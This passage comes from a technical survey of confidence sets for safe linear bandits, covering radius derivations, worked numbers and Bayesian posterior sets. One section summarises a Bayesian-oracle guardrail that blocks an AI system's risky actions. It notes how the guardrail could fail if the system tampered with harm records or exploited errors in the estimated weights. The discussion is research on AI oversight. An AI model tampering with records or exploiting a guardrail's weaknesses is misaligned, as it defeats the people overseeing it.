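$$\big\{\theta:(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t(\theta-\hat\theta_t)\le\beta_t\big\}.$$

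Multiplying out the left side gives the total squared difference between the predictions of $\theta$ and $\hat\theta_t$ on past data, plus $\lambda\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|^2$. The ellipsoid is therefore narrow in directions the learner has often played and wide in the others.

Classical statistics gives an exact confidence ellipsoid when the noise is normal and the actions are fixed in advance. With five features and $R=0.5$, its squared radius at 95% confidence is only 2.8. But *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out that this ellipsoid is no longer valid when the actions are not fixed or the noise terms are not independent and identically distributed. A bandit learner's actions are not fixed, because it chooses them based on earlier results. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) names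 three earlier papers that made errors by overlooking this dependence, and derives the radius that is now standard.

### Deriving the radius

The proof applies the mixture method to vectors. Let $W_t=\sum_{s\le t}\xi_sx_s$ be the sum of the noise terms, each multiplied by the feature vector of its action.

**One direction.** For a fixed vector $u$, the number $\langle u,x_s\rangle$ is known before the noise $\xi_s$ arrives. The sub-Gaussian condition therefore makes

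$$M_t(u)=\exp\Big(\langle u,W_t\rangle-\frac{R^2}{2}\sum_{s\le t}\langle u,x_s\rangle^2\Big)$$

a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1.

**All directions.** Now average $M_t(u)$ over a normal distribution for $u$ with mean zero and covariance $I/(\lambda R^2)$. Completing the square gives

$$\bar M_t=\Big(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det V_t}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\frac{W_t^\top V_t^{-1}W_t}{2R^2}\Big).$$

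By Ville's inequality, $\bar M_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms,

$$W_t^\top V_t^{-1}W_t\le R^2\Big(\log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}+2\log\frac1\delta\Big)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

**From noise to estimation error.** Substituting $y_s=\langle x_s,\theta^*\rangle+\xi_s$ into the formula for $\hat\theta_t$ gives

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta^*=V_t^{-1}W_t-\lambda V_t^{-1}\theta^*.$$

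The first term is the effect of noise, and the second is the bias from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose the learner knows a bound $S$ on the length of $\theta^*$. In the distance that defines the ellipsoid, the bias is at most $\sqrt\lambda S$, because no eigenvalue of $V_t$ is below $\lambda$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\sqrt{\beta_t}=R\sqrt{\log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

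In the log-determinant form of the radius, each play of $x$ multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+x^\top V^{-1}x$, so the radius grows noticeably only when the learner plays an action it is still uncertain about.

**The simpler form.** If no feature vector is longer than $L$, the eigenvalues of $V_t$ add up to at most $d\lambda+tL^2$. Their product is largest when they are all equal, so $\det V_t\le(\lambda+tL^2/d)^d$. Loosening this a little further gives

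$$\sqrt{\beta_t}=R\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S,$$

which doesn't depend on which actions the learner chose. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state it for every $d$, but it follows from the log-determinant form only if $d\ge2$, because it contains $d\log(1/\delta)$ where the other has $2\log(1/\delta)$. With one feature, the same proof supports it only with probability $1-\sqrt\delta$, or about 78% when $\delta=0.05$.

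### Worked numbers

Take $d=5$, $R=0.5$, $S=L=\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $t=10{,}000$. In the simpler form,

$$\sqrt{\beta_t}=0.5\sqrt{5\log\frac{10{,}001}{0.05}}+1\approx3.9+1=4.9,$$

so the squared radius is about 24.1. The log-determinant form depends on what the learner played.

| Past actions | $\log(\det V_t/\lambda^d)$ | $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ | $\beta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 in one direction | 9.2 | 2.95 | 8.7 |
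| 2,000 in each of five directions | 38.0 | 4.32 | 18.6 |
| Simpler form, any actions | not used | 4.91 | 24.1 |

The half-width of the interval for the value at $x$ is the radius times $\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$. Suppose all 10,000 plays were in the first direction, and the estimated cost there is 0.30. With the simpler form of the radius, the half-width is $4.9/\sqrt{10{,}001}\approx0.049$, so the cost is between about 0.25 and 0.35. In the second direction, which the learner has never played, the estimate is 0 and the half-width is 4.9. That interval is useless, since $S=1$ already implies that the cost is between $-1$ and 1.

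*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier report by the same authors, notes that a larger penalty $\lambda$ increases the bias term in the radius, while a smaller one increases the logarithmic term and the uncertainty factor $\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$. If the learner has played each of the five directions 2,000 times, the log-determinant radius is 4.04 for $\lambda=0.1$, 4.32 for $\lambda=1$, and 12.3 for $\lambda=100$. In the last case, the bias term contributes 10.

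Earlier radii were far larger. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote two, from Dani and colleagues (2008) and Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010). With the numbers above, these are about 178 and 165, unsquared. With a radius of 178, the learner would need more than three million plays in one direction to reduce the half-width there to 0.1. In a two-dimensional simulation, the new ellipsoid reduced regret about tenfold compared with the 2008 algorithm.

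The learner also doesn't have to recompute its choice of parameter every round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues test a version that recomputes it only when the determinant has grown by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, it recomputes at most 54 times in the 10,000 rounds above. In their simulation, this version used about 350 times less computation for similar regret. A safe learner can reuse an old ellipsoid in the same way, because the guarantee covers the ellipsoids from all rounds at once.

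### Optimistic reward and pessimistic cost

For a general class, finding the highest value in the confidence set can be a hard optimisation problem. For an ellipsoid there is a formula. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every $\theta$ in the set satisfies

$$\langle x,\theta-\hat\theta_t\rangle=\big\langle V_t^{-1/2}x,\;V_t^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta_t)\big\rangle\le\sqrt{\beta_t}\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

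The two sides are equal at $\theta=\hat\theta_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,V_t^{-1}x/\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$, which lies on the boundary of the ellipsoid. Therefore

$$\text{optimistic reward}=\langle x,\hat\theta_t\rangle+\sqrt{\beta_t^{\,r}}\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x},$$

$$\text{pessimistic cost}=\langle x,\hat\mu_t\rangle+\sqrt{\beta_t^{\,c}}\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

The radii for reward and cost have separate superscripts because they can differ. A later section explains why the learner may want to widen the reward set. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives the optimistic cost, which defines the permissive set. The width at $x$ is twice the second term. For a randomised policy, the same formulas apply to its average feature vector.

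*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* uses one ellipsoid for both the objective and the constraint. The loss is $\langle x,\mu^*\rangle$ and the constrained quantity is $\langle Bx,\mu^*\rangle$ for a known matrix $B$, so observing the loss also gives information about the constraint. The learner gets the pessimistic cost by replacing $x$ with $Bx$ in the formula.

The formula can be more cautious than the learner's assumptions require. In the example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and the learner wants to try the unit vector $(\sqrt{1-z^2},z,0,0,0)$, which tilts slightly into the unexplored second direction. With a radius of 4.9, the formula allows this action only for $z$ up to about 0.04. If the learner also discards the vectors in the ellipsoid that are longer than $S=1$, the largest allowed $z$ rises to about 0.17. This never discards the true vector, so the guarantee doesn't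 change, but the learner must solve a small convex optimisation problem instead of using a formula.

### Using the safe action's known cost

In the first round, the log-determinant radius above is $0.5\sqrt{2\log20}+1\approx2.2$. A safe action of length 1 then has a pessimistic cost of about 2.2, far above the limit of 0.5, so the ellipsoid alone would exclude the only action the learner knows to be safe.

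Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, solve this by removing from the estimation problem the part of $\mu^*$ that the learner already knows. Let $x_0$ be the safe action's feature vector, $c_0=\langle x_0,\mu^*\rangle$ its known cost, and $e_0=x_0/\|x_0\|$. The component of $\mu^*$ along $e_0$ must be $c_0/\|x_0\|$, so only the other $d-1$ directions are unknown. The learner proceeds as follows:

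1. Split each feature vector into a part along $e_0$ and a perpendicular part $x^\perp=x-\langle x,e_0\rangle e_0$.
2. Subtract the known contribution from each observed cost, which leaves
$$C_s^\perp=C_s-\langle x_s,e_0\rangle\frac{c_0}{\|x_0\|}=\langle x_s^\perp,\mu^*\rangle+\xi_s.$$
3. Fit $C_s^\perp$ to $x_s^\perp$ by regularised least squares, using a radius $\beta_t^\perp$ for $d-1$ dimensions.

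If $V_t^\perp$ is the corresponding matrix of past perpendicular parts, the pessimistic cost is

$$\langle x,e_0\rangle\frac{c_0}{\|x_0\|}+\langle x^\perp,\hat\mu_t^\perp\rangle+\sqrt{\beta_t^\perp}\sqrt{(x^\perp)^\top(V_t^\perp)^{-1}x^\perp}.$$

At the safe action $x^\perp=0$, and the pessimistic cost is exactly $c_0$. The cautious set is therefore never empty.

The smaller dimension itself helps only a little. Going from five dimensions to four lowers the squared radius in the simpler form from 24.1 to 20.2. With two features, the cost estimate has only one dimension. The simpler form is unproven in that case, so the learner should use the log-determinant form.

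The projection also makes it easy to find intermediate actions. Suppose the learner moves a fraction $z$ of the way from $x_0$ to another action $a$. Its perpendicular part is then $z\,a^\perp$, and the pessimistic cost is $(1-z)c_0+z\,\tilde c(a)$, where $\tilde c(a)$ is the pessimistic cost of $a$. If $\tilde c(a)>\tau$, the largest cautious step is

$$z=\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tilde c(a)-c_0}.$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $c_0=0.2$ and $\tilde c(a)=1.7$, the learner can go a fifth of the way.

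A learner that must first estimate $c_0$ by playing the safe action cannot remove this dimension. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, such a learner estimates $\mu^*$ in all $d$ directions, starting from the data it collected while estimating $c_0$.

### When the realised cost must stay below the limit

All of this limits the mean cost. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the realised cost instead.

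The action is a dose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, chosen after the learner sees a feature vector $X_t$ that describes, say, a patient. The observed cost is

$$C_t=g(\alpha)\big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+\xi_t\big),$$

where $g$ is a known increasing function with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. A larger dose therefore increases both the mean cost (if it is positive) and the spread of the noise. Dividing the observed cost by $g(\alpha)$ gives an ordinary linear regression problem, so the standard ellipsoid applies.

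If the noise $\xi_t$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\kappa$, the realised cost stays within $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$g(\alpha)\Big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau.$$

The learner doesn't know $\mu^*$, so it replaces the mean with a pessimistic estimate. The uncertainty from estimating the mean shrinks with more data, but the noise margin $\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ does not.

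Suppose $\tau=0.5$, the mean cost of a full dose is 0.8, $\kappa=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The largest permitted value of $g(\alpha)$ depends on what the learner must control:

| Requirement | Largest $g(\alpha)$ |
|---|---|
| Mean cost, known $\mu^*$ | 0.63 |
| Realised cost in one round, known $\mu^*$ | 0.48 |
| Same, with the mean overestimated by 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Realised cost in all 10,000 rounds, known $\mu^*$ | 0.39 |

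In the paper, $\delta$ applies to each round separately, although the introduction describes the guarantee as covering every round. The last row covers the whole run with a union bound, using $\delta/T$ in each round. Methods such as mixtures cannot help much here, because each round has new noise instead of a slightly updated average. Even an exact calculation for independent normal noise gives a margin of 0.44, compared with 0.49 from the union bound.

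The learner needs a reliable upper bound on the noise scale for either kind of constraint. A loose bound slows learning in both cases, and if the constraint applies to the realised cost rather than just the mean, it also lowers the dose permanently. The paper's regret doesn't include this loss, because it is measured against a learner that knows $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ but uses the same noise margin. In the example, the margin alone reduces the largest $g(\alpha)$, and with it the mean reward, by about 23%.

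Because a dose of zero has no cost, the method needs no other safe action. It can start above zero by assuming the largest mean cost that the norm bounds allow. If that cost is 1, the first dose can have $g(\alpha) = 0.40$. The paper also covers finite nonlinear classes, with the squared radius $8\sigma^2\log(|F|/\delta)$ derived above.

In experiments with ten cost limits from 0.1 to 1.0, the method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A baseline that limited only the mean cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%. The paper also tests the method on NASA battery data, with charging current as the dose and temperature as the cost. For that test, Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to part of the data and treated it as the true model, so the results don't show how the method performs when costs aren't linear.

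### Tighter sets

In *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023) build the mixture from predictions of the observations. Before each observation, the learner chooses a normal distribution for the next mean reward and may use all the data seen so far to do so. This gives an upper bound on the total squared error of the true vector $\theta^*$ on the data. The bound is small if the predictions are accurate and not too spread out.

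We can compare this directly with the standard ellipsoid. Suppose the predictions come from a fixed normal prior on $\theta$ with mean zero and covariance $(R^2/\lambda)I$. Flynn and colleagues' bound then simplifies to an ellipsoid around the same centre $\hat\theta_t$, with squared radius

$$\beta_t=R^2\Big(\log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}+2\log\frac1\delta\Big)+\lambda S^2.$$

The standard proof adds the noise and bias terms and then squares the sum. Here each term is squared separately, so the cross term disappears. The squared radius falls from 18.6 to 12.0 for the learner that played five directions equally, and from 8.7 to 4.8 for the one that played a single direction. The number of plays a direction needs to reach a fixed width falls by about the same proportion, a third to almost a half.

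Flynn and colleagues also keep the condition $\|\theta\|\le S$ in the confidence set, which helps most in unexplored directions. The exact version of their method solves a convex problem for each action, while a looser version uses a formula instead. In several hyperparameter-tuning tasks, their tighter sets led to better performance than the standard ellipsoid.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state in their earlier report that the $\log t$ factor in the general bound for vectors cannot be removed. With one feature, stitching can reduce this factor to $\log\log t$, so the need for $\log t$ must come from having several directions.

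For example, let the actions be $(1,z_s)$, and set each $z_s$ to the average of the earlier $z$'s plus the average of the noise so far. When the noise has been high, the next $z_s$ is above average, but the next noise term has mean zero and so tends to be below the past average. Least squares therefore fits a negative slope to the noise. The estimated slope stays wrong by about 1 however long the run, and the squared distance between the fit and the truth grows like $\sigma^2\log t$ for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

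The log-determinant bound also grows like $R^2\log t$ on these data. For normal noise $R=\sigma$, so no ellipsoid centred on the least-squares fit can have a smaller leading term and remain valid for every way of choosing actions. A real learner doesn't see the noise, so it cannot follow this rule exactly. A proof that uses how a particular algorithm chooses its actions could therefore give a smaller radius, but its guarantee would apply only to that algorithm.

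## Sets built from an online predictor or a Bayesian mixture

The squared radii so far came from analysing least squares on a particular class, using a union bound, a cover or a mixture. Sridharan and Yoo instead use a prediction algorithm with a guarantee on its total error for the class, and derive the radius from that guarantee.

### A set centred on predictions

In each round, the learner picks an action $a_t$. An online regression algorithm then predicts its cost from past data, and only afterwards does the learner observe the noisy cost $y_t = f^*(a_t)+\xi_t$. Call the prediction $\hat y_t$. Sridharan and Yoo assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

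$$\sum_{s=1}^{T}\big(\hat y_s-f^*(a_s)\big)^2\le\beta.$$

This measures the error against the true mean cost, which the learner never sees. The guarantee has to hold for any sequence of actions. The confidence set is

$$F_t=\Big\{f\in F:\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big(f(a_s)-\hat y_s\big)^2\le\beta\Big\}.$$

The proof that $f^*$ stays in the set takes one line. Every term is a square, so for every $t\le T$

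$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big(f^*(a_s)-\hat y_s\big)^2\le\sum_{s=1}^{T}\big(f^*(a_s)-\hat y_s\big)^2\le\beta.$$

A single event therefore covers all rounds, without a union bound over them. Sridharan and Yoo state their guarantees for the cautious and permissive sets separately for each round, but their proofs use this single event.

The argument requires the centre's values at past actions to stay fixed. When a least-squares fit changes, its distance from the truth at those actions changes, so the sum can be larger in round 50 than in round 100.

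The drawback of a fixed $\beta$ is that it has its round-$T$ value from the start, and the guarantee ends at round $T$. For a finite class, using the round-$T$ value early need not enlarge the set, because some predictors have an error bound that doesn't depend on $T$. For linear classes the bound grows like $d\log T$, so the set is larger than necessary in early rounds.

### From regret to a squared radius

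Prediction algorithms usually come with a bound on a different quantity, their regret on the noisy observations:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}(\hat y_s-y_s)^2-\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(f^*(a_s)-y_s\big)^2\le B_t.$$

(This regret does not measure lost reward.) Both sums contain the noise, so both grow in proportion to $t$, but their difference can stay small.

To turn this into a bound on the error against the truth, let $g_s=\hat y_s-f^*(a_s)$. Substituting $y_s=f^*(a_s)+\xi_s$ and expanding the squares gives

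$$\sum_{s\le t}g_s^2\le B_t+2\sum_{s\le t}\xi_sg_s.$$

This resembles the basic inequality for least squares. There, the fit depended on the noise, so the proof needed a union bound over all functions. Here $g_s$ is fixed before $\xi_s$ arrives, so Ville's inequality applies to the predictor's errors directly. With the same $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$ as before, the noise term is at most $4\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)+\frac12\sum g_s^2$ in every round, and therefore

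$$\beta_t=2B_t+8\sigma^2\log\frac1\delta.$$

The size of the class now enters only through $B_t$.

The conversion works only if the predictor chooses $\hat y_s$ before seeing $y_s$. A predictor that could copy $y_s$ would have zero squared error on the observations, and therefore very low regret, but its total squared distance from the truth would be the sum of the squared noise, about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The pseudocode in the 2025 conference version of Sridharan and Yoo's paper lists $y_t$ among the inputs to $\hat y_t$, but $y_t$ should affect only later predictions.

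**Finite classes.** A simple predictor gives each function a weight proportional to $\exp(-\frac12\times\text{its squared error so far})$ and predicts the weighted average. When all values lie in $[0,1]$, the function $\exp(-(p-y)^2/2)$ is concave in $p$. By Jensen's inequality, its value at the weighted average is then at least the weighted average of its values. Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds gives

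$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}(\hat y_s-y_s)^2\Big)\ge\frac1{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}\big(f(a_s)-y_s\big)^2\Big).$$

Keeping only the term for $f^*$ on the right and taking logarithms gives $B_t=2\log|F|$. With $\sigma=1/2$, the squared radius is $4\log|F|+2\log(1/\delta)$. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.05$, this is 33.6, compared with 19.8 for the least-squares set. Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which combines the functions more carefully than by averaging, has regret of at most $\frac12\log|F|$, which reduces the squared radius to 12.9.

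**Published conversions.** The idea goes back to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2012), in *Online-to-Confidence-Set Conversions and Application to Sparse Stochastic Bandits*. They start from the same inequality but bound the noise with a mixture, which gives

$$\beta_t=1+2B_t+32\sigma^2\log\frac{\sigma\sqrt8+\sqrt{1+B_t}}{\delta}$$

for $\delta\le1/4$. It covers every round without a fixed horizon, and $B_t$ may depend on the data, so the set stays smaller when prediction turns out to be easy. Because this radius can grow, a function that has left the set may return.

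Sridharan and Yoo's conversion (their Lemma A.1) also covers other loss functions. They adapt it from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), where a learner uses the same kind of set to decide when to ask an expert to compare two actions. For squared loss with costs and observations in $[0,1]$, the lemma gives $2B_T+28\log(4\log T/\delta)$.

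The table uses the weighted-average predictor above, with $|F|=1{,}000$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Conversion | Squared radius |
|---|---|
| Single $\lambda$ | 33.6 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2012) | 65.9 |
| Sridharan and Yoo | 212 |

The $\log\log T$ in the last row is again avoidable, but most of the gap comes from the constant, which is 28 here and 2 in the single-$\lambda$ proof.

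### Linear and sparse models

For linear costs, Sridharan and Yoo use the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a form of regularised least squares that includes the current feature vector before it predicts. Its error bound is of order $d\log(T/(d\delta))$. Take the five-dimensional example from the previous section, with observations in $[0,1]$. The standard regret bound for this forecaster is then

$$B_t=1+5\log(1+t/5),$$

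which is 39.0 at $t=10{,}000$. The resulting squared radius is 84, compared with 18.6 for the standard ellipsoid when the learner plays five directions equally. The regret bound multiplies the logarithm by the largest possible squared observation, which is 1, and the conversion then doubles it. The ellipsoid multiplies it by the squared noise scale, which is 0.25.

The fixed horizon adds to this in early rounds. At $t=100$, a radius that grows with the data would be 38 instead of 84.

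The learner can recover part of the loss by recentring the set. The vectors within $\beta$ of the predictions form an ellipsoid centred at the least-squares fit to the predictions instead of the observations. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) describes this recentring. If the predictions don't lie exactly on a linear function, the radius shrinks by their squared distance from this fit.

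*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) improves the constants in such conversions. It also notes that predictors that output a single deterministic number give sets that are too wide by at least a factor of $\log n$ after $n$ observations.

The main advantage of a conversion is that a better predictor gives a smaller set. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári use this for sparse models, in which only $k$ of the $d$ features affect the outcome and the learner doesn't know which. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) treats the same case using Gerchinovitz's predictor, whose regret has order $k\log t$. With 1,000 features of which five matter, the leading term is a multiple of $5\log t$ instead of $1{,}000\log t$.

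A learner with a limit on the running total can use a regret bound without building a confidence set. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) requires the total cost to stay within a fixed factor of a baseline policy's. If the total squared error over $m$ predictions is at most $\beta$, the predicted and true totals differ by at most $\sqrt{m\beta}$. With $m=10{,}000$ and $\beta=33.6$, this is about 580, or 0.058 per round. The paper's own margin, which has larger constants, would be about 6,800. Such a bound barely limits the error for any one action, since the predictions could still have an error of 1 in each of 33 rounds.

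### Yes-or-no feedback

Sometimes the feedback is only a yes or a no, such as whether a patient reports a side effect. Sridharan and Yoo model the probability of a yes as

$$\phi(f^*(a))=\frac1{1+\exp(-f^*(a))},$$

so $f^*(a)$ is the log-odds. Their constraint $f^*(a)\le0$ means that a yes is at most as likely as a no. For a limit of $\tau$ on the probability, the limit on the log-odds is $\log(\tau/(1-\tau))$.

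The natural loss here is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual answer. As a function of the log-odds, it has curvature $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. Let $\nu$ be the smallest curvature over the allowed range. The loss of a prediction then exceeds that of the truth by at least $\frac\nu2g_s^2$, minus a noise term, and the same supermartingale gives

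$$\beta_t=\frac4\nu B_t+\frac2{\nu^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

Lemma A.1 has the same first term, but its second term is $\frac{16+24\nu}{\nu^2}\log(4\log T/\delta)$.

If log-odds lie between $-1$ and 1, then $\nu\approx0.197$. A finite class has a predictor with regret $\log|F|$, so with 1,000 hypotheses the squared radius (in squared log-odds) is about 296, compared with about 3,680 from the lemma. Changing the log-odds by 1 changes the probability by at most 1/4, so 296 corresponds to at most 18.5 in squared probabilities, similar to the earlier radii. For linear predictors, Sridharan and Yoo cite an efficient algorithm with regret of order $d\log T$.

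The conversion works badly for rare events. If probabilities can be as low as 1%, $\nu=0.0099$ and the factor $2/\nu^2$ rises from 52 to over 20,000. A learner whose hypotheses are already probabilities can avoid this factor by coding the answers as 0 and 1 and using squared loss.

### The posterior weight of the truth

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight and updates the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The resulting mixture is an online predictor that outputs a probability distribution instead of a single number.

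Let $w_0(f)$ be the prior weight of $f$ and $w_t(f)$ its posterior weight after $t$ observations. Let $p_f(y)$ be the probability that $f$ gives to the next observation, given the past and the chosen action, and let $\bar p(y)=\sum_fw_t(f)p_f(y)$ be the mixture's. Bayes' rule for the true hypothesis, turned upside down, is

$$\frac1{w_{t+1}(f^*)}=\frac1{w_t(f^*)}\cdot\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_{f^*}(y)}.$$

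The observation comes from $p_{f^*}$, so the expected value of the last factor is

$$\sum_{y:\,p_{f^*}(y)>0}p_{f^*}(y)\,\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_{f^*}(y)}\le\sum_y\bar p(y)=1.$$

The inverse weight of the truth is therefore a non-negative supermartingale that starts at $1/w_0(f^*)$. It is an exact martingale if the mixture gives no probability to observations that are impossible under the truth. By Ville's inequality,

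$$w_t(f^*)\ge\delta\,w_0(f^*)\quad\text{for every }t,\text{ with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound, which it traces to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), and shows that it is nearly tight. Suppose the truth has prior weight 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives it 100%. If that observation occurs, the truth's weight drops to about 0.0005, which is 5% of its prior, and stays there if the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on.

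The learner keeps every hypothesis $f$ whose posterior weight $w_t(f)$ is at least $\delta$ times its prior weight $w_0(f)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true hypothesis in all rounds simultaneously. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build confidence sets from the same ratio of prior to posterior.

**Comparison with the union bound.** Let $L_t(f)$ be the total log loss of $f$. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $g$ by at most $\log(1/w_0(g))$, and $f$ is in the set exactly when its loss exceeds the mixture's by at most $\log(1/\delta)$. Combining the two with $g=f^*$, every function in the set satisfies

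$$L_t(f)\le L_t(f^*)+\log\frac1{w_0(f^*)\,\delta}.$$

With equal prior weights, $w_0(f^*)=1/|F|$ and the last term is $\log(|F|/\delta)$, as in the union bound. For 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 9.9. A prior weight of 0.1 on $f^*$ would reduce it to 5.3, and a weight of one in a million would increase it to 16.8. A poor prior slows learning, but the guarantee still holds as long as $f^*$ has some weight.

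The $\log(|F|/\delta)$ terms in the two sets bound different quantities. For normal noise, log loss is squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, up to a constant. The posterior set therefore contains functions whose squared error on the data exceeds that of the true function by at most $2\sigma^2\log(|F|/\delta)$, while the least-squares set contains functions whose distance from the centre is at most $8\sigma^2\log(|F|/\delta)$.

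In the four-action example, the least-squares set with $\delta=0.05$ rules out $f_3$ after 819 plays of the safe action. The posterior set rules it out after 170 plays, assuming equal priors, normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, and observations whose average exactly equals their expected value. In a real run, the posterior set's number varies considerably with the noise.

The derivation assumes that each hypothesis gives the full distribution of the observations, but for regression it is enough that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$. If the learner computes the weights as though the noise were normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the inverse weight of the true hypothesis is still a supermartingale.

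### Blocking harmful actions

Bengio and colleagues want to use such sets as a guardrail on an AI system. Before the system acts, the guardrail computes the probability of harm under each plausible hypothesis and blocks the action if the highest probability exceeds a threshold $C$. The actions that pass form a cautious set, with the probability of harm as the constrained quantity and $C$ as its limit.

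The paper gives three bounds. Write $h_f$ for the probability of harm under $f$, given the action and everything observed so far.

The first theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. It selects the hypothesis $f$ with the largest product of weight $w_t(f)$ and probability of harm $h_f$. After some finite number of observations, the selected hypothesis's probability of harm is at least the true one from then on. The theorem gives no formula for that number, so an operator can't tell whether the system has reached it.

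The second holds in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$, even when the system's own actions affect the data:

$$h_{f^*}\le\max_f\frac{w_t(f)\,h_f}{\delta\,w_0(f^*)}.$$

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and $\delta=0.05$, the denominator multiplies everything by 20,480, so the bound is often above 1 and useless.

The third applies under the same conditions and is more practical. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha<\delta\,w_0(f^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest $h_f$ among the kept hypotheses is at least the true value in every round. The proof shows that the true hypothesis is among those with weight at least $\alpha$. That set is never larger than the kept set, so a guardrail could use it with the same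 guarantee.

The bounds assume that the class is finite or countable and that the truth has positive prior weight. In the paper's example of the second condition failing, the truth is a fair coin and the only two candidates are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. The log of their weight ratio is a random walk, so each candidate's weight comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. The third bound also needs a lower limit on $w_0(f^*)$ to set $\alpha$, but the set that compares each weight with its own prior does not need this limit.

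The system need not observe harm directly, but if it doesn't, every hypothesis must specify what counts as harm. Suppose one hypothesis is about actual harm and another is about recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the two predict the same data, so their relative weights stay fixed. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

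Keeping hypotheses that no safe observation can rule out can also make a learner too cautious, because some of them may imply that harmless actions are harmful however much data arrives. A cautious set gets stuck this way in Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility theorem. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The paper tests the guardrails on a bandit with ten actions, each described by ten random binary features. The reward is normal with variance 1, and its mean is the number of the action's features that belong to a hidden subset. The 1,024 possible subsets have equal prior weight. The agent seeks high rewards, but a reward above a threshold makes the bandit explode and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps.

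For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. In 10,000 episodes per setting, values of $\alpha$ near zero made the guardrail reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Values near 1 allowed frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the probability of harm over the posterior, and neither was consistently better.

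Above $\alpha=1/1{,}024$, the theory gives no guarantee. Overall, the estimated harm was still at least the true harm much more often than the bound guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, large values of $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

Even a perfect bound on each action doesn't make a whole episode safe. A guardrail that used the true hypothesis still allowed many explosions at $C=0.1$. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps would be $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

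With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate every posterior weight exactly. For a realistic system, Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate the weights and search for the alarming hypotheses. The proofs don't cover errors in those estimates. Stopping the system that proposes actions from exploiting those errors is an open problem listed in the paper.

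## Why reward is widened more than cost, and what the radius costs in regret

A valid confidence set keeps a cautious learner within its cost limit, but doesn't guarantee low regret. The best safe action may be outside the set of actions the learner treats as safe because its cost is still uncertain, and the learner may never take the actions that would reduce that uncertainty.

### When the best action is missing

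Without a cost limit, the learner plays the action $a_t$ with the highest optimistic reward. If the confidence set contains the true reward function, then

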